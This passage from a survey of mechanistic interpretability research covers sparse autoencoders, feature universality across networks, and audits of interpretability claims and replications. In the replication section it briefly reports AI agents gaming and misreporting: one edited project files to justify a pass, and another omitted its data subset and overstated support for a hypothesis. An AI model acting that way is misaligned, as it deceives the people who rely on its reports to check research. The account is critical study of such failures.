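L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and L₀ is its loss when zeros replace it. Leask and colleagues report that the dictionary with 768 latents recovers 91.5 per cent of the loss and one with 98,304 recovers 98 per cent. Both figures are measured against zeroing a whole layer, which is a very low standard. If zeroing raised the loss from 3 to 13, recovering 98 per cent would leave a loss of 3.2, and the model would give the correct token roughly 18 per cent less probability than it normally does. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2024 that passing GPT-4's activations through an autoencoder with 16 million latents made GPT-4 perform like a model trained with about a tenth of the computation.

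Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The error was easier to predict than they had expected. A linear function of the original activation predicted 15 to 72 per cent of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary, and another predicted 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in its size. Larger dictionaries mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones.

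The linearly predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, as one would expect if it contained features they had not yet learned. At a fixed sparsity, the rest stayed about the same in the middle layers. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the unexplained share of variance followed

0.186 + 2.708·n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of latents. Going from 16,384 to about a million latents reduces this from roughly 31 to 22 per cent, and no number of latents would bring it below 18.6. That limit is an extrapolation for one family of autoencoders, and a different method might do better. Engels and colleagues also found that both parts of the error raised the model's loss in proportion to their size, so the stubborn part is not harmless noise.

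A sparse autoencoder can also use latents to represent activity that doesn't affect the model's output. Dan Braun and colleagues found that activations varied most along a direction that had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary autoencoder used 593 latents for this direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activations used two. However, autoencoders trained purely on the output learned different latents from different random seeds, so this training did not produce canonical units either.

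### Detecting concepts

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested whether probes work better when trained on latents instead of activations. The latents are computed from the activations, so they cannot contain extra information. But if one latent already corresponds to the desired concept, a probe should need fewer examples to find it and be less easily misled by bad ones.

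The researchers collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or the sport an athlete plays. They trained probes on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. The baselines were five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, applied to the raw activations. In most comparisons, they tested whether adding latent probes to the baselines improved results when the best method was chosen on validation data.

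With plenty of data, this person would choose a latent probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and do slightly worse overall. Latents also didn't improve results on average when there were as few as two training examples, when the classes were very unequal in size, or when up to half of the labels were wrong. When the test data differed from the training data, for example because it was in another language, latent probes often did worse than logistic regression.

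Some of the latents were irrelevant. For example, a probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a latent for materials in scientific experiments. The latents' descriptions helped the researchers find such problems, as well as errors in the datasets, but simple baselines could reveal similar ones.

### Steering

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compares ways of making Gemma-2 models include a given concept in their answers. A language model gives each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is low if any one of them is low, so grades of 2, 2 and 0.2 give 0.5.

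| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a single direction | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 0.165 |

Supervised methods also beat latents at detecting the same 500 concepts. But the benchmark chose latents by their automatically generated descriptions, which can lead to the wrong latent when a description is poor. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead chose and labelled latents using examples of each concept. Steering then came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but remained below prompting. Latents can therefore steer much better than *AxBench* first suggested. However, this method needs labelled examples, which removes one of the main advantages autoencoders have over supervised methods.

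### DeepMind's reassessment

In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that probes on sparse autoencoder latents were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. They made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues wrote that the DeepMind team had also moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards specific safety problems on which it could measure progress.

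The decision attracted attention because this team had released Gemma Scope, but it was a judgement about where to direct effort, not additional evidence about what latents are. The evidence behind it is also not entirely independent, because Nanda and another DeepMind researcher co-wrote the study of 113 probing tasks.

### The case for latents

These comparisons all start with concepts that somebody has already named. A supervised probe can find only such concepts, while an autoencoder produces millions of candidates without needing labels. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet included latents for security flaws in code, sycophancy and deception. These are selected successes, and the researchers did not measure how well the latents would work as monitors.

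In a more controlled example, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to identify a person's profession from data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. For Pythia-70M, a human annotator read descriptions of the 67 latents that most influenced the classifier and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the group where the classifier did worst rose from 24.4 to 76 per cent, while removing random latents changed nothing. For Gemma-2-2B, it rose from 18.2 to 50 per cent. A classifier built from 20 hand-picked keywords scored 67.7 per cent with Pythia and 86.7 per cent with Gemma, so removing latents worked better only in Pythia.

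Individual latents can also have large effects. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 questions correctly, but got only 48.1 per cent right when the prompts included harmful intent. Suppressing one latent associated with refusal raised accuracy to 93 per cent. Nobody measured what else the change affected.

Newer methods improve some of the scores. Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues found in 2025 that transcoder latents were easier to interpret than those of autoencoders trained on the same model. In the attribution graphs, 61 per cent of influence avoided error terms with a cross-layer transcoder, compared with 37 per cent with separate transcoders for each layer. Matryoshka autoencoders can reduce absorption by building in a hierarchy, but the model may not have that hierarchy. Shi and colleagues found no audit of transcoders as thorough as those of autoencoders.

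In 2026, some researchers dropped the assumption that each unit is a single direction. Thomas Fel and colleagues recovered concepts in image models as blocks of several dimensions. Usha Bhalla and colleagues studied curved representations in Llama-3.1-8B and found that five autoencoder designs all spread each curve over many more latents than it has dimensions. In the representation of calendar years, some latents responded to a decade and others to a final digit. If different runs agree on subspaces but not on directions, groups of latents are better candidates for the model's units than individual latents. Researchers would still have to show that the model computes with those groups.

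### Outcomes

| Wording | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders trained from different seeds find the same latents | Matching of latents across runs in several models | Refuted as stated; small dictionaries with a sparsity penalty come close |
| Each latent corresponds to one indivisible feature | Absorption, with ablations; decomposition by meta-SAEs | Refuted as stated |
| A latent for a concept activates whenever the model represents that concept | Comparison with probes, and ablations, on a spelling task | Refuted as stated |
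| Existing dictionaries capture everything the model uses at a layer | Reconstruction errors that raise the model's loss | Refuted as stated |
| Latents detect named concepts better than ordinary probes do | 113 probing tasks; *AxBench* | Refuted as stated, on average |
| Latents steer as well as supervised methods do | *AxBench*, with automatic and with supervised choice of latents | Mixed: the result depends on how researchers choose the latents |
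| Autoencoders find unnamed concepts that simpler methods would miss | Selected examples without a systematic comparison | Untested |
| Groups of latents are the model's own units | Subspaces that recur across runs, but no test of whether the model computes with them | Untested |

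## Do different networks learn the same features and circuits?

Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that separately trained models have features in common and form analogous circuits. If the strongest form of this universality claim were true, researchers could list features once, in a kind of periodic table, and look them up in every new model. They would have to start again with each model if the claim were mostly false. It is hard to tell whether models share features, because even two dictionaries trained on the same model often contain different ones.

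The claim that different networks learn the same features and circuits has at least three versions. One is that the same kinds of component recur across networks, as induction heads do in every major family of open language models. Another is that networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm. A third is that they represent inputs in the same way, so that inputs with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in another. Two networks could use the same algorithm but carry it out with different features.

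Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four families of vision networks, along with neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. They called this evidence "anecdotal" and said a proper test would have to establish what each feature is and then show that the same weights connect the features in every network. Correlated neurons would not be enough, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same photographs.

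### The same task from different seeds

Small networks make such a test possible. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues trained networks to combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two of the 120 ways to reorder five objects. They proposed that the networks turn each element a into a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that multiplying matrices has the same effect as combining elements. The network then gives each possible answer c the score

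tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹))

where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c, and tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. For the right answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has the highest possible trace. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the score becomes 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had already found.

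Chughtai and colleagues found signs of this algorithm in two architectures trained on seven groups, with four seeds each. But for most groups, the algorithm can use different matrices. For the 120 reorderings, one option is a single number, 1 if the reordering takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Other options use matrices of four, five or six rows. In 50 runs that differed only in their seed, the networks learned different options and different numbers of them. Most often they combined the single number with one of the four-row options, and they never used the six-row one. The researchers had expected the networks to learn the simplest options, but they often learned larger matrices as well.

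They concluded that the family of algorithms is universal but the particular features are not. Later work has made the claim about algorithms less certain. Dashiell Stander and colleagues (2024) analyzed networks trained on the same reordering task and described a different algorithm, based on subgroups. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) then found both explanations incomplete. It is hard to determine whether two networks run the same algorithm while researchers still disagree about which algorithm a single network runs.

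### Clocks and pizzas

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found two algorithms for modular addition itself. Both place the numbers around a circle. The "clock" algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found, adds the two angles. The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points:

½(cos wa + cos wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

and likewise for the sines. The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre whose angle is half that of the answer.

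In the earlier example of 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 270 and 150 degrees is in the direction of 210 degrees. The midpoint for 3 + 11 is at 30 degrees, on the same line through the centre but on the opposite side. Doubling either angle gives 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock, the right answer to both sums. The network therefore only has to identify the line, which divides the circle like a cut through the centre of a pizza.

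Unlike the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm can't identify the sum from a single circle when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 3 and 9, for example, is the centre, which lies on every line and so doesn't indicate which sum is correct. A network can compensate by using several frequencies, since a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another. Because of this weakness, a pizza network's scores depend on the difference between a and b, which researchers can use to tell the two algorithms apart.

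Transformers with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, and transformers forced to attend equally to both numbers learned the pizza algorithm. When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the mix of the two designs, the learned algorithm changed abruptly from one to the other. Some networks ran several algorithms in parallel. Networks can therefore learn different algorithms even with identical training data and near-perfect accuracy. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single, more abstract procedure. That may well be true, but anyone editing a network would still need to know which version it used.

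### Neurons and latents in language models

Nobody knows the full algorithm of a large language model, so researchers compare parts of different models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons in GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds. They measured how strongly each neuron's activity correlated with that of every neuron in the other models over 100 million tokens. For a baseline, they repeated the measurement after randomly rotating the other models' neurons. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had counterparts that correlated much more strongly than this baseline.

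Many of these universal neurons had a clear meaning, such as a particular letter or position in the text. Interventions showed that some also had a recognisable function, such as switching off an attention head. The low percentage probably underestimates how many features the models share, because two networks could spread the same features over their neurons differently.

Michael Lan and colleagues (2024) paired sparse autoencoder latents that were active on the same text in two models, then tested whether latents with similar directions in one model had partners with similar directions in the other. The arrangements of directions matched significantly better than they did under random pairing, especially in the middle layers. However, the models compared were from the same family, such as Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, and the team discarded many latents that lacked a clean partner. The result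 shows that part of the arrangement recurs, but not how large that part is.

A latent with no match in another model may also reflect the autoencoder rather than the model. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), large dictionaries trained on the same activations from different seeds matched on only 54.5 per cent of latents.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The boldest version of the claim covers networks trained on different kinds of data. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become larger and more capable, whether they learn from images or text. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we perceive are shadows of ideal forms.

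They supported the proposal with a mathematical argument. Certain training methods make the similarity between two observations a and b approach

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

plus a constant, which measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If images and sentences each recorded every event in the world exactly once, both would have the same co-occurrence statistics, and networks trained on either would learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that real images and sentences do not correspond so neatly. No photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

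Huh and colleagues' main experiment used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found its ten nearest neighbours according to a vision model, and the ten nearest neighbours of its caption according to a language model. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of neighbours that appear in both lists. Better language models had higher scores with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. Chance would give about 0.01. They left open whether 0.16 meant strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

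### What better controls changed

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can score higher on similarity measures even if their representations have nothing in common. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure, compares the pairwise similarities between inputs in one network with those in another. With n inputs and d dimensions, two sets of unrelated, evenly spread random vectors score about d/(n + d). For 1,024 inputs, that is 0.43 with 768 dimensions and 0.89 with 8,192. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so they are more likely to get a high score by chance.

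Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that images no longer had the right ones, and repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. If τ is a score that only 5 per cent of shuffled runs exceed, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the real score s is below τ. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

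This control removed most of the apparent convergence in CKA. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly match in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart those inputs are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure also differ in what they compare, so the difference in results is not simply one between local and global structure.

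Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned whether those neighbours were really close. Among 1,024 assorted images, a car's nearest neighbour may just be the only other vehicle. When they searched 15 million images instead, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger set, a car's nearest neighbour in the vision model might be a car in the same pose, while its nearest neighbour in the language model might be a caption about the same make of car.

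A score of 0.008 is still far above the chance level, which is below one in a million here. But a harder test alone cannot explain the drop, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored 0.35 to 0.62 under the same conditions. Agreement between vision and language models remained stable, however, when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1 per cent of its size. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, so Koepke and colleagues argue that the agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' control also concerns broad categories.

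The tendency of better language models to agree more with vision models also depended on how it was measured. It disappeared for the ten nearest neighbours among a million images. In the original setup, newer language models partly continued the trend when Koepke and colleagues ranked them by how well they predict text, but agreement levelled off when the ranking used tests of reasoning and knowledge.

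Short captions omit much of what an image shows, which could have explained the gap, so Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words. Agreement rose with caption length but stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. On the full ordering of distances between images, vision and language models reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between two vision models. The fine-grained arrangement is consistent within each kind of model but differs between the two kinds.

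*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. Similar architectures process the same text in similar ways even before training, so a high CKA is not by itself evidence that two models have learned the same things.

### Scores that are too low

Similarity measures can also miss features that networks share. If one network has a neuron for a single feature and another has a neuron that mixes that feature equally with two other features, their correlation is only 1/√3, or about 0.58. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained pairs of toy models with 64 features and found that models with different seeds packed the same features into neurons differently. In models with 16 or 32 neurons, the similarity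 score rose sharply when they compared sparse autoencoder latents instead of neurons. In models with eight neurons, it fell, perhaps because those models had few features in common.

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, proved that CKA has the same problem, although it ignores how features line up with neurons. If two networks store the same n features in m dimensions, along independent random directions, their expected score is about

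m / (m + n)

Two networks that represent exactly the same 900 features in 100 dimensions would have a similarity score of 0.10. By the same calculation, two networks with 600 dimensions that share only half of their 900 features would score higher, at about 0.20.

Trained networks probably do not learn their directions independently, so the effect may be smaller in practice. Liu and colleagues found that latents from pretrained vision and language models were more alike than the raw activations, as superposition would predict. This is suggestive, but some of the similarity may come from the data, since autoencoders also find interpretable latents in networks with random weights.

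Measures that compare coordinates directly can miss similarities between networks, because the residual stream has no built-in orientation and separate training runs can produce rotated versions of the same representation. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) applied an autoencoder trained on one Pythia-70M model to eight others with different seeds. In most layers, its reconstructions were worse than using the average activation every time. After McCann fitted one rotation for each pair of models at each layer, the autoencoder explained 85 to 99 per cent of the variance.

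However, good reconstruction is weak evidence of shared features. In McCann's smaller test model, the autoencoder also explained 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in random noise with the same average and correlations as the real activations. The activity of individual latents is more informative, and in the Pythia models its average correlation between seeds rose from less than 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44 after the rotation. This suggests substantial but partial overlap. McCann also reports that nearly all decoder directions matched across seeds before the rotation, which is hard to reconcile with randomly rotated streams unless the autoencoders had similar starting weights.

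*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses an intervention to test whether a rotation can map vectors from one model to another. For each word, it finds the vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, roughly aligns these vectors between language and vision models. Adding a word's rotated vector from a text-only model to one region of an image changed which object a vision-language model reported there. This is better evidence than a similarity score because the shared arrangement affected the output. But the vision-language model had also learned from text, and object names are the kind of broad category on which Koepke and colleagues also found agreement.

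### Outcomes

| Wording | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Some components recur in separately trained networks | Induction heads in many model families; neurons in GPT-2 against rotated baselines | Confirmed |
| Most neurons have a counterpart in a network trained from another seed | Correlations between five GPT-2 models | Refuted as stated; shared features may be spread over different neurons |
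| Networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm | Clock and pizza networks for modular addition | Refuted as stated; the algorithms may belong to one family |
| Networks with the same design and data learn the same features | Fifty seeds on one group operation | Refuted as stated |
| Different language models arrange their features similarly | Paired latents against random pairs, within model families | Confirmed in a narrower form: for latents with a clear partner |
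| Vision and language models converge on the same representation as they improve | Shuffled captions, larger image collections and newer models | Confirmed in a narrower form: they share broad categories, but not fine detail |
| A high similarity score shows that two networks have learned the same things | Random vectors and untrained networks | Refuted as stated |
| A low similarity score shows that two networks represent different features | Proof and toy models with known features | Refuted as stated |

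## How well do published claims match their evidence?

Later tests refuted several hypotheses as originally worded, because the wording went beyond what the original experiments could show. For example, a successful probe does not show that a model uses the probed property, and finding one faithful circuit does not rule out others. Several researchers have audited published papers to measure how common such overstatement is, and two teams have built AI agents that rerun or redo the experiments.

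### Unstated assumptions

An experiment supports a causal claim only under certain conditions. For example, if patching an activation changes a model's answer, this shows that the model normally computes the answer there, provided the patch did not open a route that the model never otherwise uses. Economists call such conditions identification assumptions and usually state them early in a paper. Lin and Liu looked for these assumptions in ten interpretability papers, including the study of the indirect-object circuit and two founding studies of sparse autoencoders.

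| Question about each paper | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it state its identification assumptions in a section of their own? | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Does it include a test that could prove them false? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Does it offer a score, such as faithfulness, as causal support without stating the assumptions? | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The two papers that kept scores and assumptions apart were both critiques of existing methods.

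Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand and one person coded them, so the counts are not an estimate of how common the problem is. Some of the coding also seems too harsh. Lin and Liu record no test that could have refuted the indirect-object study, but its researchers searched for sets of heads that would show their circuit to be incomplete, and found some. Lin and Liu also mistakenly place the latents of Bricken and colleagues in GPT-2, when they came from a one-layer transformer. The zero in the first row is probably right, but interpretability papers don't customarily include a separate section on assumptions, and six of the ten papers discussed some of their assumptions elsewhere.

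For an extension to 30 papers, two people coded only the titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. They again found no section on identification assumptions. This adds little, because an abstract would rarely mention such a section even if the paper had one. The coders also agreed on only 57 per cent of papers about whether the authors disclosed any assumptions. Cohen's kappa corrects such figures for chance:

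κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of papers on which the coders agreed and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Here κ was 0.26, which implies that they would have agreed on about 42 per cent of papers by chance. They agreed more often about whether a paper used a score in place of assumptions (κ = 0.43). Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers did so.

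### Claims that outrun their methods

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. They used the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which has three rungs:

1. Association: a probe can predict from a model's activations whether it will refuse a request.
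2. Intervention: adding a direction to the activations makes the model refuse more often.
3. Counterfactual: the model complied with one particular harmful request, but would have refused it if a certain activation had been different.

Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. The researchers scored each claim as

gap = max(0, rung of the claim − rung of the method)

The third rung of the ladder includes words such as "encodes" and "computes", as well as "the circuit", which suggests that there is only one. A paper that reports a probing result as "the model encodes X" has a gap of 2 rungs between its claim and its evidence, and one that reports an ablation as having found "the circuit" has a gap of 1.

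Of the 185 scorable claims, 99 (53.5 per cent) had a gap between claim and evidence. Most gaps were a single rung. Gaps were as common in the body of papers as in abstracts, so lack of space does not explain them. For 12 of the 99 claims, the gap depended entirely on a conventional verb or the word "the". Counting those 12 as having no gap lowers the rate to 47 per cent.

The rate also depends heavily on who codes the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main set of codes, with some human oversight. When seven language models, including Opus, coded the same claims from a fixed prompt, the share with gaps ranged from 34 to 66 per cent across models, and Opus's figure was 42 per cent. The definition of a single word can also change the rate substantially. The instructions to the coders put "encodes" on the third rung, while a checklist for authors at the end of the same paper puts "X encodes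 Y" on the first.

Joshi and colleagues warn against citing their figure as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. They coded sentences by what a reader might take them to mean, ignoring hedges such as "may encode". One of the five papers they used to calibrate the coding described an algorithm as fully reverse-engineered. Its methods could not establish that, but several groups have replicated its results.

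### Failed runs and failed claims

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that runs a project's code, tries to reproduce the results without seeing the report, and tests whether the findings extend to another model or new data. Of the 30 interpretability projects it evaluated, more than 90 per cent had at least one reproducibility failure.

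This failure rate does not measure how often published findings fail. Only ten of the projects came from human researchers. An AI research agent produced the other 20, half of them attempts to repeat known results and half studies of new questions. A project also counted as a failure if it missed one item on the reproducibility checklist in any of three runs, and one of the items was whether the code repeated itself. On average, the human projects passed 78.9 per cent of checklist items, and the AI agent's projects passed about 75 per cent.

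Many failures were technical, such as missing software packages or arrays of the wrong shape. One of the human projects contained an invalid notebook file. Another, about erasing concepts from language models, lacked the code for two of the experiments in its paper. Other researchers cannot check these results from the published files, though the results may still be correct.

A claim may survive even when a rerun gives a different number. The research agent had looked for a circuit that completes acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of the circuit's quality. MechEvalAgent obtained 0.72, outside the permitted margin of 5 per cent. The research agent had failed to report that it used only the first 20 examples, but the circuit did slightly better on the full data.

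In another project, the research agent repeated the indirect-object study and wrote that the results strongly supported the hypothesis. However, its circuit retained −4.2 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, meaning that it slightly favoured the wrong one. This result contradicts the agent's conclusion, but it is no evidence against the original circuit, which human researchers have tested many times.

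MechEvalAgent missed 20 of the 87 failures that three of the paper's authors found when they checked the same projects by hand, one person to each project. It also found 51 that they had missed. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass. Still, it agreed with the human checkers more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 45 per cent for versions that could read the paper and code but not run anything.

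Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, gave three AI systems a harder task. The systems had to test the main claim of each of 16 recent papers without seeing the paper or its code, so each had to design its own test. Human experts scored Mechanist, the team's own system, between 83 and 92 per cent for its use of data, experimental design, execution and analysis.

These scores rate the quality of the work, so a careful experiment that contradicted the paper could score higher than a careless one that agreed with it, provided the system explained the discrepancy plausibly. The evaluation does not report how many of the 16 claims held up. The lowest-scoring system, AI Scientist, often used up its budget on missing software and unusual file layouts. A simple count of failed reproductions would have made these failures look like evidence against the papers.

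### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was standard at the time found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to track the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number that would pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal methods have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its demonstration uses a version of BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some correlations between the activations and the reviews' sentiment were statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. If a researcher runs 600 such tests on noise, about 30 will be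 significant by chance, and a standard correction for the number of tests removes most of these false positives.

A probe also read the sentiment from this untrained network with some success. Correcting for the number of tests does not solve this problem, because a random network can still pass on information about the words it receives. The right comparison for a trained network is therefore a set of copies with random weights. If k of B random copies score at least as high as the trained network, then

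p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 copies matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or 0.048. Other baselines take even less compute. Researchers can randomise one block of the network, rotate the residual stream or shuffle the labels, all without retraining.

A baseline has to suit the claim it tests. If an untrained network yields latents similar to a trained network's, that is evidence against the claim that the latents show what the trained network learned, but not against the claim that they reflect a real property of the text.

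*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls random baselines a low bar, because a trained network can beat all of them and still have many rival explanations. To make this problem precise, it treats an explanation e as a simplified model that answers questions about the network, such as what happens if someone removes a certain head. The explanation's error is

L(e) = E[D(a(q), aₑ(q))]

where a(q) is the true answer to question q, aₑ(q) is the explanation's answer, D measures the difference, and E is the average over the chosen questions. The questions identify an explanation if it alone has the lowest error.

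Suppose a model has two independent routes to an answer, A and B. If researchers test only whether each route works with everything else disabled, "A produces the answer" and "B produces the answer" both get perfect scores. But removing A refutes the first explanation, because the model still produces the answer through B, and removing B refutes the second. Further tests can therefore rule out an explanation that fit the earlier ones perfectly.

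### Proposed standards

Lin and Liu want authors to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. The paper should also list its assumptions, explain how each could fail a test or what would follow if it were wrong, and discuss how the conclusions would change. Lin and Liu answer the objection that such rules are premature by arguing that authors already rely on these assumptions, whether or not they write them down. They concede that sections listing assumptions could become boilerplate. A more basic limitation is that listing an assumption does not test it, although it gives critics something specific to test.

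Another proposal is to set criteria for success. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim about the cause of a behaviour should predict the effects of an intervention and make clear what would count as failure. They imagine a neuron that makes a translation model choose the masculine Spanish word for "doctor". If all the doctors in the data are men and all the men are doctors, nobody can tell whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men. Only a response to doctors would suggest bias. A male nurse should activate the neuron only if it responds to men, so a fair test needs such examples.

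Criteria are most useful when researchers set them before seeing the results. Joshi and colleagues did this in their own audit, requiring agreement between coders to score above 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The seven models passed with 0.66 when they classified methods but failed with 0.56 when they classified claims, a score that might have been accepted if the threshold had not been set in advance.

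Some researchers prefer to judge interpretability by its usefulness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that a test of usefulness also needs a baseline, since an uninformative method might do equally well. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. This exemption seems right, but it no longer applies once readers cite those hypotheses as results.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, propose a public platform where researchers could post replications, negative results and criticisms of a paper at any time, and gradually turn them into guidelines. Their main example is the dispute over how small networks learn to combine permutations, where peer review of the two conflicting papers did not reveal that each was only partly right. They respond to the objection that standards stifle new ideas by proposing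 to keep the guidelines minimal and open to revision. They have not yet recruited any of the volunteers the platform depends on.

### Why nobody knows the replication rate

Checking other people's work brings little recognition. Lan and colleagues note that researchers compete to publish new results, and that small corrections and negative findings rarely become papers. Many of these findings therefore end up in forum posts, chat servers and private messages, where later readers may never see them. Checking is also slow. In the study by Bai and colleagues, human checkers needed an average of 3.35 hours for each human-written project, even with access to the code.

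It is also unclear what should count as a replication. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that researchers have not agreed which population of models a claim covers, or how to sample from it. Trott examined attention to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia model, with nine random seeds for each. Attention heads that specialise in this appeared after about 1,000 training steps in all of the models, but their positions in the network varied more than their timing. A claim about which layer contains these heads might therefore fail to replicate across these models, even though a claim about when they form would replicate.

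*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a forum post, describes a failed attempt to repeat a study in which some Claude models showed awareness of their own internal states. The original data fit the claim that large models generally acquire this ability late in training, but they also fit narrower claims about Anthropic's training methods or its most capable models. Because Meta trained Llama, the failure is evidence against only the broadest of these claims.

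No one has measured a true replication rate for mechanistic interpretability. To do so, researchers would have to draw a random sample of published claims, define what counts as a successful replication, and then repeat the experiments. They would also need to report results from the original models separately from results on new ones.

Joshi and colleagues came closest to collecting the data. For each claim, they searched later papers, code repositories and forum posts for replications, and recorded 0 for success, 0.5 for partial success, 1 for failure or "NA" if they found no attempt. They published no totals, and the part of their analysis script that would tabulate them is disabled. Any totals would cover only the claims that someone had chosen to retest, which are probably the best-known ones.
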